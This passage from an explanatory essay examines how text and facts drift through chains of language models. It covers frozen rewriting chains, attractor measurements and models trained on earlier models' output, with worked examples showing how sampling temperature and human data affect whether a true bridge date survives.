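Language models can also reshape an artificial language. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), two models communicated in an initially random language, which slowly became more structured. The researchers then added generations of new learners. One example language in the paper has endings that mostly mark the number of objects, but it often ignores colour. The word "ginupitite", for instance, means three objects of a particular shape, whether they are orange, green or blue.

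None of these words was true or false, so the experiments don't measure accuracy directly. But they show how a message can become easier to pass on by losing information that the learners were trying to preserve. A news story could lose the difference between an arrest and a caution in the same way.

### Rewriting a text that is still in view

Kirby also describes an experiment that he and Tamariz ran, in which each participant copied the previous person's abstract drawing. In one version, the drawing being copied stayed in view, and the drawings remained about as complex as the first one. In the other version, the researchers took it away as soon as the participant began to draw. Those drawings became simpler over the generations, and computer files of them compressed to a smaller size.

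Chains of language models differ in a similar way. In some, a frozen model, whose parameters never change, rewrites a text given in its prompt and passes the result to another copy. The model can refer back to the whole text while it writes, and errors damage only that text. In others, each new model trains on text written by the last one and afterwards has only its parameters to rely on. Errors in this kind of chain can remove a fact from the model itself.

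*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of frozen chains covered here. The researchers gave six models 20 texts written by people, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each chain had 50 steps, and they ran every combination of model, text and instruction five times. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

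To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line for each property that predicts its final value from its initial value:

final = I + s × initial.

The attractor is the point where the final and initial values are equal, I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. For example, if texts of 1,000 and 2,000 characters end up at 600 and 700 characters, the slope s is 0.1 and the intercept I is 500. The attractor is then at about 556 characters, with a strength of 0.9.

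Looser instructions led to stronger attraction. The effect was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, which fits the idea that close copying leaves less room for a model's own tendencies. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Average text length fell with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B but rose with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral.

The result of a single step was often a poor predictor of the result of the whole chain. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at first, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. Perez and colleagues point out that developers usually test and tune models on single answers, so they could miss such effects.

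The measure of attractor strength shows how little the end of a chain depends on its starting point, but not whether the texts have become alike. If the final lengths were random and unrelated to the initial ones, s would be zero and the measure would give the attractor maximum strength. In the two Llama 3 models, positivity ended up clustered around two separate values, which a single attractor can't describe.

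None of the four properties is accuracy. Other work on frozen chains comes closer to measuring it, but the results are mixed. Perez and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which chains of models showed human-like biases concerning gender stereotypes, threats and social information. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that people who retell stories are also more likely to pass on negative, social and stereotypical information, but being memorable does not make a threat more likely to be true.

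On the other hand, Perez and colleagues also cite Chuang and colleagues, who found that language models, unlike people, have a strong bias towards producing factual information. A frozen model that knows the facts could correct a false story while passing it on, much as the student in Sperber's example corrects a misspelling. But the correction depends on what the model has learned, so a model that had absorbed one of Slocum's implanted falsehoods might "correct" a true story instead.

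### Training on the last model's text

When each model is trained on the previous model's output, the main worry has been model collapse. Perez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shumailov and others in which such models sometimes converged on the most likely outputs and lost the rarer ones.

Rare claims can disappear even if no model is biased. Suppose each model in a chain matches the frequencies in its training text perfectly, then writes as many documents as it trained on. If a claim appears in one of a hundred documents, the chance that the next hundred documents all omit it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A larger collection doesn't help a claim that appears only once, because the chance is also about 37% with a million documents. Once a claim is gone, later models can't learn it from the chain. Real models would probably lose rare claims sooner, since they may not learn them at all.

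In the first bridge example, with its 40 correct documents and six wrong years, chance slightly changes the number of documents giving each year in every generation, until only one year is left. Since copying is unbiased, these changes don't favour any year, including the correct one, so the probability that a year is the last one left equals its original share. The disagreement therefore disappears, but the chain ends with the correct year, 1932, in 40% of cases and with a wrong year in 60%.

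Developers may well use low-temperature sampling to generate training text, which makes the more common version of a claim more common still with each generation of models. Suppose every model writes at a temperature of 0.5, and writes enough that chance hardly matters. The table shows the share of 1932 in each model's training text, both when the original human documents make up half of that text for every model after the first and when they are left out.

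| Training text for | Six wrong years, model text only | Six wrong years, half human text | One wrong year, model text only | One wrong year, half human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model (all human) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Second model | 73% | 56% | 31% | 35% |
| Third model | 98% | 65% | 16% | 32% |
| Fourth model | Over 99.9% | 68% | 4% | 29% |
| Long run | 100% | 68% | 0% | 25% |

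Repeatedly learning and passing on content removes errors that are scattered, so the true version becomes dominant, but if the errors agree, the same process removes the true version within a few generations.

A common proposal for preventing collapse is to keep human data in the training mix. This works in the example, where neither year ever disappears, but the human data also contain people's mistakes. In the last column, the right year settles at 25%, below its 40% share of the human documents, because each model's sharpened output over-represents the more common, wrong year. A larger proportion of human text would bring the figure closer to 40%, but not above it.

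### What could keep a chain close to the truth?

Griffiths and Kalish's formula does not represent whether a language, or a claim, is true. A chain of learners will tend to favour whichever account they find easier to adopt, whether it is the true one or a myth, so the drift towards what is learnable has no fixed relationship to truth.

A chain can also make the preference for a simple falsehood permanent. In the earlier example of simplicity bias, a learner preferred a shortcut that was right 90% of the time to the full account until it had seen 383 questions. Suppose one learner in a chain sees only 300 and adopts the shortcut. Its answers will all follow the shortcut, so they will contain none of the exceptions that would have exposed the mistake. The next learner would have no reason to adopt the full account, even after studying a million of those answers.

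Fresh evidence from outside the chain changes where it settles. In the two-language example, the irregular language settles at 15% when learners sample. If every learner also hears one item from the original irregular speaker, with the same 20% noise, and treats both items as equally good evidence, the irregular language settles at 32%. More items from the original speaker would raise that further, because learners in each generation weigh their prior against new evidence.

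People could also check the text before the next model trains on it. Suppose that all sixty wrong documents in the bridge example agree, and that each model matches its training frequencies. If somebody removes a tenth of the remaining wrong documents before each round of training, the share of 1932 rises from 40% to about 85% after twenty rounds. A weak preference for truth can therefore build up as a weak preference for brevity can, even when the errors agree.

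Low-temperature sampling can defeat such a check. If the models write at a temperature of 0.5, removing one wrong document in ten before each round is no longer enough, because each model's output strengthens the majority by more than the check weakens it. Removing one in five would be enough for 1932 to eventually take over.

The check also has to test whether a claim is true. The filter in Kirby's second experiment preserved distinctions because it removed ambiguous words, and the communication game preserved them because a vague word made the other player pick the wrong picture. Neither would have detected a clear but false claim about the bridge. Checking the year requires something like the county archive, or the date on the bridge itself. A filter that used another language model trained on the same guidebook would keep documents with the wrong year and remove those with the right one.
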